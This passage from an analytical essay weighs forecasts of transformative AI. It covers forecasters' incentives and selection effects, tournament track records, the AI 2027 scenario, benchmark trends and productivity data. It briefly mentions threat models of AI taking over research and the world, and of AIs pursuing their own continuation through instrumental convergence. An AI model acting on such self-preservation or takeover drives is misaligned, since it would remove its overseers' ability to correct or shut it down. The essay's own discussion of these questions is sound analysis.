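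Some economists who come to share his view leave the profession. Becker observes that many of the most influential people working on the economics of AI are former academic economists or people who, like Leopold Aschenbrenner, would otherwise have become academics. A survey of university economists misses them. Their absence makes universities seem more sceptical than the people who trained there, and their arrival makes the groups they join seem more convinced.

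### Money and the AI companies

The simplest explanation of short timelines is that they are good for AI companies' business. A company that investors expect to automate most office work by 2030 can raise money on better terms than one that makes useful writing software. Employees who own shares also gain.

The incentive is real, but it is hard to say how much of the forecast it explains. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the European think tank CFG, finds inflated valuations and widespread "AI washing", in which firms exaggerate AI's role in what they sell, but also substantial revenue and clearly demonstrated abilities. Investors reward both real progress and exaggeration, so a high valuation could reflect either.

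Some of what company leaders say would also make odd advertising. Growiec and Prettner note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned chances of roughly 10 to 25% that AI will end in catastrophe, and have kept building it. Such warnings may help sell AI by making it sound powerful, but people with nothing to sell share the fear. Becker stresses that the forecasters he trusts include some with no direct financial interest, and Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts are among the most alarming although he no longer works at OpenAI.

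The AI experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues, about half of whom work at AI companies, gave the same median growth forecast for 2025–2029 as economists did. This suggests that financial incentives are not the main reason people forecast a boom, since they should also sway ordinary staff at those companies. The bias may be stronger in people who speak for a company. Amodei's predictions should therefore count for less than equally confident ones from someone with his knowledge and no company to run, but they still deserve some weight because few people have seen as much unreleased AI as he has.

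AI companies also have growing ties to academic economics. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'We are driving in the fog'* that Anton Korinek is on leave at Anthropic and that the chief economists of Anthropic and OpenAI both signed "We Must Act Now". *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025), a paper from the NBER workshop, takes its picture of transformative AI, a "datacenter full of geniuses", from an essay by Amodei. Chatterji lists both Duke University and OpenAI as his employers. The paper poses research questions and doesn't depend on the picture coming true. But when economists adopt a company's description of the future, even as an assumption, it becomes more familiar, and familiar predictions often seem more likely than they are.

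### Who joins, and whom they know

Selection probably influences forecasts more than money does. People who think AI will transform the world by 2033 have a stronger reason to work on it than people who think it will matter about as much as spreadsheets did. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* is a career guide for economists who want a future with transformative AI to go well, so it will hold little interest for most people who think that future is a century away.

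Suppose one economist in ten expects transformative AI soon, and these economists are twenty times as likely as the rest to move into AI safety. Then 69% of those who move will already expect it soon. A visitor who polled them after the move might conclude that studying AI safety had convinced two-thirds of them, even though it had convinced none. I made up these figures to show how strong this selection effect can be. Nobody seems to have measured it, which would require asking people when they expect transformative AI before they choose a career.

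Once people enter the field, they keep meeting the same colleagues. The career guide thanks Phil Trammell and Donghyun Suh, who have both written about growth with Korinek. Korinek helped to organise the statement "We Must Act Now" with Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Cunningham, and led the work on Anthropic's scenarios. Cunningham and Becker are colleagues at METR, whose report on Anthropic was the main reason AI Futures moved its forecast to 2027. The people behind the guide, the statement, the scenarios and the forecast overlap or rely on one another's work, so the agreement among the four is weaker evidence than it might seem to a reader who came across them separately.

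Sharing sources is normal in small fields, and sceptics do it too. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel borrowed Acemoglu's formula, and official forecasters read the same journals as everyone else. Agreement within either circle is therefore weaker evidence than the number of people who agree suggests. CFG, for example, argues from the convergence of technical progress, investment and experts' shortened timelines. If investors and experts were both reacting to the progress, CFG has only one independent piece of evidence.

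Funders belong to these circles too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a foundation with a fund named Navigating Transformative AI. In April 2026 George Rosenfeld, a deputy director there, wrote to his friends and family to explain why AI could transform the world in the coming years and why that worried him. The foundation then published the letter as *A personal letter on transformative AI* because it wants more people to have such conversations. While at Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI and Tom Davidson wrote his report on explosive growth. The Future of Life Institute paid for the national security survey while campaigning against superintelligence.

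Researchers who want grants can see what such funders care about, which probably influences the questions they ask more than the answers they get. There are many surveys of when AGI will arrive, but hardly anyone funds surveys of when experts expect AI to disappoint. The record is fairly reassuring about the answers. Davidson concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain, and the Forecasting Research Institute, where two of the national security report's four authors came from, has published a median expert date of 2050.

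### Does knowing the arguments change minds?

People who worry about AI often say that sceptics haven't read the arguments. Field (2025) tested a version of this claim in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, then said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

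The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that we can always switch it off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those in the other saw future AI as an agent that might develop drives of its own. Respondents least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field reports in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but his table implies that 37% knew at least a little about it, so the exact figure is uncertain.

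The survey can't show that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to safety arguments, though Growiec and Prettner cite it for that claim. A correlation doesn't reveal which came first. People may become frightened by reading about instrumental convergence, or read about it because they are already frightened. Terms such as "coherent extrapolated volition", another of the four, are also one community's jargon, so the test may measure whom people talk to as much as what they understand. The correlation between any two answers Field linked could be as low as 0.25, at which one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

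The survey also provides little evidence about timing. When Field writes that people with the tool view prefer "shorter AGI timelines", he means that they *want* AGI sooner. The survey item closest to a forecast was the statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed with it. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93 and safety researchers 1.86. Safety researchers were also much more inclined to think that existing methods can produce AGI.

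The difference would be striking if the sample included more safety researchers. Field's nine averages for them are all multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimal places, so there were probably seven. Most came through the Cambridge fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. They may be right, but their shared background makes their answers close to a single source of evidence.

### What presses on policymakers

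Politicians have their own reasons to say little about what AI might be like in 2032. A member of the House of Representatives elected in November 2026 serves until January 2029, and would have to win twice more to be in office when the median national security specialist expects AGI. If she backed an unpopular precaution, she would take the blame now, and somebody else might get the credit. Her time also goes to the issues voters ask about, such as rent and immigration. More than half of the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

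These pressures explain silence and delay better than they explain disbelief. They also can't explain the budget forecasts CBO makes for Congress, because CBO doesn't face elections and its forecasts run to 2056. A better explanation is that CBO's staff are economists, who expect roughly what other economists expect. If so, CBO's forecast of 1.8% and the median economist's forecast of 2.5% are not two independent reasons to doubt a boom.

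Advisers carry views from one group to another. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Jason Furman, Gita Gopinath and Gina Raimondo, who have all held senior policy jobs, among the signatories of "We Must Act Now". Windfall Trust, the publisher of *Brief #13*, recently brought more than 40 people from economics, technology and public policy to a workshop in Washington. An official who left the workshop more worried would have learned something, but from people the organisers had chosen.

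Lobbying is harder to assess because it can push expectations either way. A company seeking subsidies has reason to tell a senator that AI will transform the economy, but if it also opposes a new law, it has reason to tell her that AI is ordinary software. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that the opportunities of AI, not its risks, have driven many political decisions in 2025 and 2026. He blames a backlash against sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024. Amodei runs one of the companies that officials listen to, so he can observe this closely but is not a neutral judge of it. He is also describing what officials want from AI, which could be the same whether they expect it to add 0.1 percentage points to growth or ten. Among the social explanations, those for policymakers' views have the least direct evidence.

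### Economists change their tone in 2026

"We Must Act Now" had more than 200 signatures when it came out on 13 July 2026, and Axios reported two days later that it was approaching 2,000. The signatories included Paul Krugman on the left, Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson on the right, and, according to KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026), executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Sixteen Nobel laureates signed, so an economist who feared seeming credulous in September 2025 could now join them in warning of a possible transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution.

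Brynjolfsson told the *New York Times* that there had been "a notable change in the profession", according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy*. As one of the organisers, he had reason to want this to be true, but Daron Acemoglu's signature supports his claim. Acemoglu had called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", and he still doubts that AI will move as fast as its promoters claim. But recent advances have made him more worried about workers, and he told the *Times* that it would be very costly if AI did to office work what robots did to factories, only faster. He can sign and worry more about workers without raising his estimate of growth.

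Furman is a similar case. Around the time he signed, he judged AI's effect on total employment so far to be "small to zero", according to Windfall Trust. A person can believe that and still think the next ten years might be very different.

Other evidence from that summer suggests economists were still divided. In June, the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists about AI and jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three gains, according to an extract from the newsletter *Platformer* in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The Windfall Trust says the same survey found a near-even split over whether AI is *already* reducing employment. One account may have misreported the question, or the newspaper may have asked both questions. Either way, only a minority of the 16 seem to have expected AI to reduce employment overall.

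It is hard to tell how much of the change reflects revised views. Economists may have changed their minds after seeing better AI. Or many may have thought for years that a transformation was possible and said so once it was safe, which is the cascade Becker was hoping for. Either explanation would produce the same signatures. Growth forecasts might help distinguish them, because an economist who had only become more outspoken would give the same number as before. But the economists' forecasts from Karger's team and LEAP both date from February 2026 or earlier, at least five months before the statement, so they can't yet show which explanation is right.

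## How earlier forecasts turned out

A forecaster's employer and contacts give only indirect reasons to trust her. Her past forecasts are better evidence if they were about the same kind of question. Someone who foresaw that AI would win a gold medal in mathematics has shown some understanding of AI, but not that she can predict its effect on wages. There are now many scored forecasts of what AI can do, but hardly any of how it affects the economy.

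### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of argument hardly changed either group's forecasts.

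The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. For four of these questions about tests of AI, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group of forecasters had given to the actual outcome.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
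|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Brier score measures how far such forecasts were from the truth. For one event it is

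(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. AI did reach gold-medal level, so a forecast of 2%, roughly what the superforecasters gave, scores (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96. A forecast of 9% scores 0.83, and one of 50% scores 0.25. Anyone who had shrugged and said 50% would have beaten both groups. Over all four results, the superforecasters' probabilities average 0.82 and the experts' 0.58.

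A good forecaster can still score badly on a single question. Suppose someone gives 2% to each of fifty unlikely events and one of them happens. She scores 0.96 on that one and almost zero on the rest, for an average of about 0.02, which is excellent. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

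The experts may have been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI partly because they were more optimistic about technology in general, since the same optimism made them less accurate on other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. These questions depended on costs and construction as well as on what was technically possible, so they are arguably a better guide to AI's economic effects than a mathematics medal is.

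Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. *Forecast verification*, a guide to scoring weather forecasts, defines skill as improvement over an unskilled reference, and by that standard the typical participant had no skill. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits simple rules, but it remains true that someone who extended the trends in 2022 would have done at least as well as the experts.

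### Later forecasts of what AI can do

LEAP's panellists also underestimated AI on the first of their questions to be resolved. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

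The experts' error is less serious than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems. Their forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so they were too low by about three. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the best earlier models had solved one problem each, but not the same one, and that between them they had solved three.

Two other LEAP questions are nearly settled. For one, panellists forecast in spring 2026 how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR's May result for Claude Mythos was just over three hours, already above the public's median.

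The other concerns the Millennium Prize Problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2027. The more optimistic experts often cited Google DeepMind's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI, not DeepMind, had claimed a result on those equations. Mathematicians may need a long time to check such a claim, and the prize can't be awarded until at least two years after publication. If the question resolves as "yes", a forecast of 10% will score 0.81.

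*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP's experts also expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of research-style mathematics problems. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, after corrections to the problems. So cautious forecasts of how AI would do on tests of ability have repeatedly been too low.

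The people who expected fast progress did better, but they were only partly right. At the start of 2025, 421 people took an AI Digest survey. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This makes them a good sample of people with short timelines, though not necessarily of enthusiasts, since three-quarters also saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

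| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
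| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Their forecasts for the tests were good. Two were almost exact, two were clearly too low, and only the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. That overestimate may be due to flaws in the test. According to The Decoder's figures, OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Verified and found faulty checks in at least 82 of its 500 problems, so a model solving them honestly could probably not have reached the forecast 88%.

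Within this group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast 2025 no better than people who expected them later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores imply for timelines, so a good record of predicting scores doesn't show whose timeline to believe. Epoch's example is Eli Lifland of AI Futures and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades although he worked on models of explosive growth.

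Tests also favour AI because people choose tasks that are easy to mark. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, tried to avoid this in January 2026 by predicting a wider range of achievements. She picked five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones she gave about 20%. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. It may have been able to organise a child's birthday party, though she knew of no case where it had. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding for a hundred guests.

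Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had expected, though she noted that even her tasks were unusually easy to specify. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, while logistics was about on schedule. An economist would find that pattern familiar, since much of the work in the economy is more like logistics than like competition mathematics.

Cotra's influential 2020 model of when transformative AI would arrive shows that people who take the prospect seriously can also be too cautious. According to a retrospective quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she foresaw the growth in spending on computers but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found the easy improvements.

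Forecasters have also misjudged AI's progress at forecasting. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people at forecasting social and political events. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks that was probably true then but that AI is now close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but contests run by others support his view. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The professionals had won by 20 points per question in spring 2025.

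### Forecasts of rapid change

The most detailed recent forecast of upheaval is *AI 2027*, which its authors have graded themselves. It was a scenario and not quite a prediction. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be, and that its dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

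AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, events that the scenario, published in April 2025, set for the start of 2027 would happen around the end of that year. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. AI sped up AI research less than the team had expected, mainly because the team now thinks it was helping less at the start than they had assumed.

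The team got 65% by averaging within categories first. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and the team didn't want those to dominate. For the length of coding tasks, AI progressed at 1.04 times the pace in the team's original model but only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. Whether that forecast looks accurate therefore depends on whether a reader compares progress with the model or the graph.

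In August 2026 the team put the pace of AI progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. Progress may have sped up, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also drops some predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 test scores that had come out low, so its figure isn't quite comparable with the earlier one. The scenario was least accurate about people's reactions. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which seems not to have happened, and the team calls its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error. The AI Digest's forecasters made the same mistake.

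The scenario has been roughly on pace so far, which is a real achievement for a story that many readers took for science fiction. But its early chapters describe better models, more revenue and bigger data centres, which many sceptics would have accepted. The disputed claims, that AI takes over research and then the world, come only in the later chapters, and early accuracy is much weaker evidence for those.

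Most predictions by heads of AI companies are for dates still to come. Murphy and colleagues found that they predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The dates for two other predictions have passed. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. By most people's standards it wasn't, though "smarter" is vague enough that he could dispute this. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. It hadn't come true for programming in general, which is what most listeners had taken him to mean.

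Anthropic has also predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%, but gave the company some credit for naming a date. That seems fair, because a company that never commits to a forecast can't be wrong, and it's tempting to rate it above one that does commit.

In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. In 1965, Simon wrote that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. He was one of the founders of AI research and knew as much about the technology as anyone, but both predictions were wrong by decades. They are the standard example people use to warn against trusting insiders.

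People who cite Simon's forecast about machines usually leave out his views on the economy. Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, did not expect mass unemployment or an age of plenty. He wrote in 1966 that the world's economic problems would remain problems of scarcity, and that automation was a bogeyman. He was broadly right about the economy, though his forecast of what machines would be able to do, made at about the same time, was badly wrong. He may have been right by luck, since his economic views would have faced a much harder test if the machines had arrived when he expected.

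Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists also combined two claims. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and assumed that hospitals would then not need them. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still need radiologists. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. His prediction about image analysis was early but not absurd. His advice failed because he assumed that AI able to analyze images could replace radiologists, who also talk to patients, advise surgeons and answer for mistakes.

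### Forecasts of economic effects

Economists' own record is mixed. They largely missed the productivity boom of the late 1990s. In the middle of that decade, official and private forecasters expected the American economy to grow by little more than 2% a year. From 1996 to 2000 it grew by over 4% a year, which left it about 10% larger than they had expected. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, was the best-known exception. In 1996 he argued that the official statistics did not capture gains from computers, and he resisted colleagues who wanted to raise interest rates.

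Then forecasters missed the end of the boom. In January 2001, CBO expected growth of about 3% a year for a decade, but actual growth averaged less than 2%. The financial crisis of 2008 explains much of that gap, but productivity growth had already slowed. In both cases forecasters assumed that recent trends would continue, and they were wrong when those trends changed. That is a reason to doubt the economists' 2.5% forecast. But the earlier forecasts were off by one or two percentage points, and transformative AI would mean a much larger error.

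Economists did better during the automation scares. In 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Johnson that computers and automatic machines were breaking the link between jobs and incomes. Two years later, a national commission that included the economist Robert Solow replied that technology eliminates jobs, not work. The number of American civilians with jobs rose from about 69 million in 1964 to nearly twice that by 2000.

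The scare returned in 2013, when Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Ten years later, unemployment was below 4%. Frey and Osborne had estimated what machines might be able to do, not how many workers would lose their jobs, but newspapers often reported the figure as a forecast of job losses. These episodes justify some scepticism about predictions of mass unemployment. They can't settle what would happen with AI that did nearly everything people do, because the machines in each case did only part of it.

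The oldest relevant forecast is by John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1930 that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high a century later. That required growth of only 1.4 to 2.1% a year, which rich countries have broadly achieved. He was wrong about how people would use the gains, because he expected them to work only about 15 hours a week by then. But extending ordinary growth worked well across a century that included antibiotics, jet engines and the internet.

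Almost no forecasts about AI itself can be scored yet. The ten-year periods in Acemoglu's estimate and CBO's projection end in the mid-2030s, and the five-year period in Karger's survey of economists ends in 2029. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports one of the few results, from a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated AI systems' test scores and slightly overestimated economic indicators, though the overestimate was small enough to be due to chance.

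Revenue is the measure closest to an economic effect that has a proper record of forecasts, and even enthusiasts' forecasts were too low. The AI Digest's forecasters expected about half the revenue that the three companies reached. Their starting figure was partly out of date, but Epoch calculates that a correct one would still have led them to predict at most about $19 billion, compared with the actual $30.4 billion. Cotra's forecasts were also much too low for revenue but somewhat too high for test scores, which Planned Obsolescence calls the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

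Leopold Aschenbrenner had been bolder, sketching annualised AI revenue of about $100 billion by 2026. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), using figures from that spring, judges revenue to be well behind his projection. By August this was less clear. Reuters put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion, so the two companies together had passed his figure, although neither had alone.

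The three companies' revenue of $30.4 billion in 2025 was about 0.1% of American GDP, and some of it came from abroad. A forecaster could be wrong about it by half without any effect on her forecast for economic growth. But the revenue does show that customers found AI worth paying for sooner than expected, which is evidence against the view that progress on tests has had no practical value.

### Few questions and selective memory

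The superforecasters' four misses in 2022 are weaker evidence than they look, because the same advance in language models raised the scores on all four questions. If a forecaster correctly gives each of four events a 10% chance, all four will happen once in 10,000 tries if they are independent, but once in ten if they always happen together. The true figure must lie somewhere between. The later misses on LEAP's questions make bad luck a less likely explanation, but they don't rule it out, since they also depend on language models continuing to improve.

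People also tend to remember the forecasts that did well. In 2021 Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says, half-joking, that he got it all right. He did remarkably well, but the same essay lists mistakes. He predicted American limits on chip exports to China for 2024 and AI's success at the board game Diplomacy for 2025, though both happened in 2022. He also predicted a flood of AI propaganda that did not appear. People still read his post because it did well. If 200 people had written such forecasts, each with a 2% chance of doing as well by luck, we would expect four to do so, and nobody would now be discussing the rest.

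Kokotajlo deserves more credit than this arithmetic suggests. He has kept publishing forecasts with dates and numbers and has graded them publicly, so his later record is harder to attribute to selection. But nobody seems to have made the list needed to judge the minority and majority views fairly. It would include Simon's twenty-year forecast and Musk's forecast for 2025 along with Kokotajlo's successes, and the boom the majority missed along with the scares it rightly dismissed.

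Even a complete record of short-term forecasts might not show whom to trust about the long term. Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and how much long-term risk people saw. The next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Another is about labour-force participation in rich countries, and will be one of the tournament's first tests of a forecast about the economy rather than about machines.

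## What capability tests, economic data and market prices show

Long-range forecasts take years to score, but new tests of AI, economic statistics and bond prices appear every month. This evidence helps us choose between two views only where they predict different things. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2036 expects AI to pass harder tests in 2026, but so does an economist who expects steady progress in AI and economic growth of 2.5%, so another passed test gives neither much reason to change their mind.

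| Evidence | What short timelines predict for 2026 | What the majority view predicts for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI | Rapid progress, perhaps speeding up | Steady or rapid progress |
| AI research | AI does a growing share and speeds it up | AI helps, but people and computing power limit the pace |
| Productivity and jobs | Small effects that soon grow quickly | Small effects that grow slowly |
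| Real interest rates | Well above normal, if investors agree | Within their usual range |
| Investment in AI | As much as companies can finance | Enough to supply a large industry |

### How fast AI is improving

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives AI the same tasks. AI usually succeeds at tasks that take people a few minutes and fails more often as they get longer. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

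chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how steeply success falls, and *h* is the AI's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. The AI itself may need only minutes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of skills. Epoch AI gives each model an ability rating and each test a difficulty rating, choosing them so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score on the test as closely as possible. This lets it compare models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, so only changes in the index matter.

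| Model | Date | METR's 50% time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

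METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March METR corrected its method, which cut recent values by up to 20%, and the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since put the doubling time at about four months. At that pace, a 16-hour horizon in March 2026 would reach a month of full-time work in spring 2027 and a year in summer 2028. If it doubled every seven months instead, it would reach a year in spring 2030.

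These dates assume that the trend continues, and they describe software tasks that AI completes half the time. To replace a programmer, AI would need to succeed much more often, and on messier work. Still, short timelines depend on AI continuing to improve quickly, and so far it has. A plateau in 2026 would have counted heavily against them but had little effect on the economists' growth forecasts, which hardly depend on rapid progress.

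### Why the hardest tests no longer measure well

METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough for the best models to fail. A handful of results can therefore move the estimate by hours. Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR has to know how long they take, and timing a month-long task means paying a professional for a month.

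Other tests have no unsolved problems left. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem on the hardest tier of FrontierMath that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The next model can hardly score higher, even if it is much better at mathematics. Tests at this level are also hard to write correctly. When Epoch revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

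A score can also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model. Both scores show a very large gain in six months, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether Astra still has a weakness on these games.

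### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September the company added that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they deserve some caution.

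OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and according to Help Net Security, they had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

An outside test found a similar limit. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Because there were just two cases, the test shows only that good engineering doesn't guarantee good research.

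None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving as a result. If AI had doubled the pace of progress across the industry, the Epoch index should now be rising by about 30 points a year, twice its rate of about 15 since 2024. It rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the public record shows no sustained doubling caused by AI. The index's growth did speed up by about 90% after April 2024, but Claude was writing very little of Anthropic's code at the time, so automated research is a poor explanation.

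METR's more recent estimate that development at Anthropic was moving twice as fast as in earlier years doesn't contradict this, because it covers only one company and models take months to train and release. If the estimate is right and other companies have sped up similarly, the index should start to climb faster in 2027. A faster climb would be evidence for short timelines, because people who believe in them expect such an acceleration and most others don't.

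### Productivity and young workers

Output per hour in American business grew by roughly 2 to 3% in both 2024 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Too little work involves AI yet for it to explain much of the increase. Korinek's team at Anthropic estimates that AI was involved in about 1.4% of American work in mid-2026. If it cut the cost of that work by 27%, the saving that Acemoglu took from early experiments, it would have raised productivity by about 0.4% since ChatGPT's release, or 0.1 percentage points a year.

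An effect of that size fits both views. Among the forecasts that Cunningham collected, the Penn Wharton Budget Model has AI adding at most 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth, peaking in 2032. Epoch AI's model allows growth above 20% a year, but only once AI has automated about 30% of tasks. So little of the economy's work involves AI that even that model gives no reason to expect a boom in the 2026 figures.

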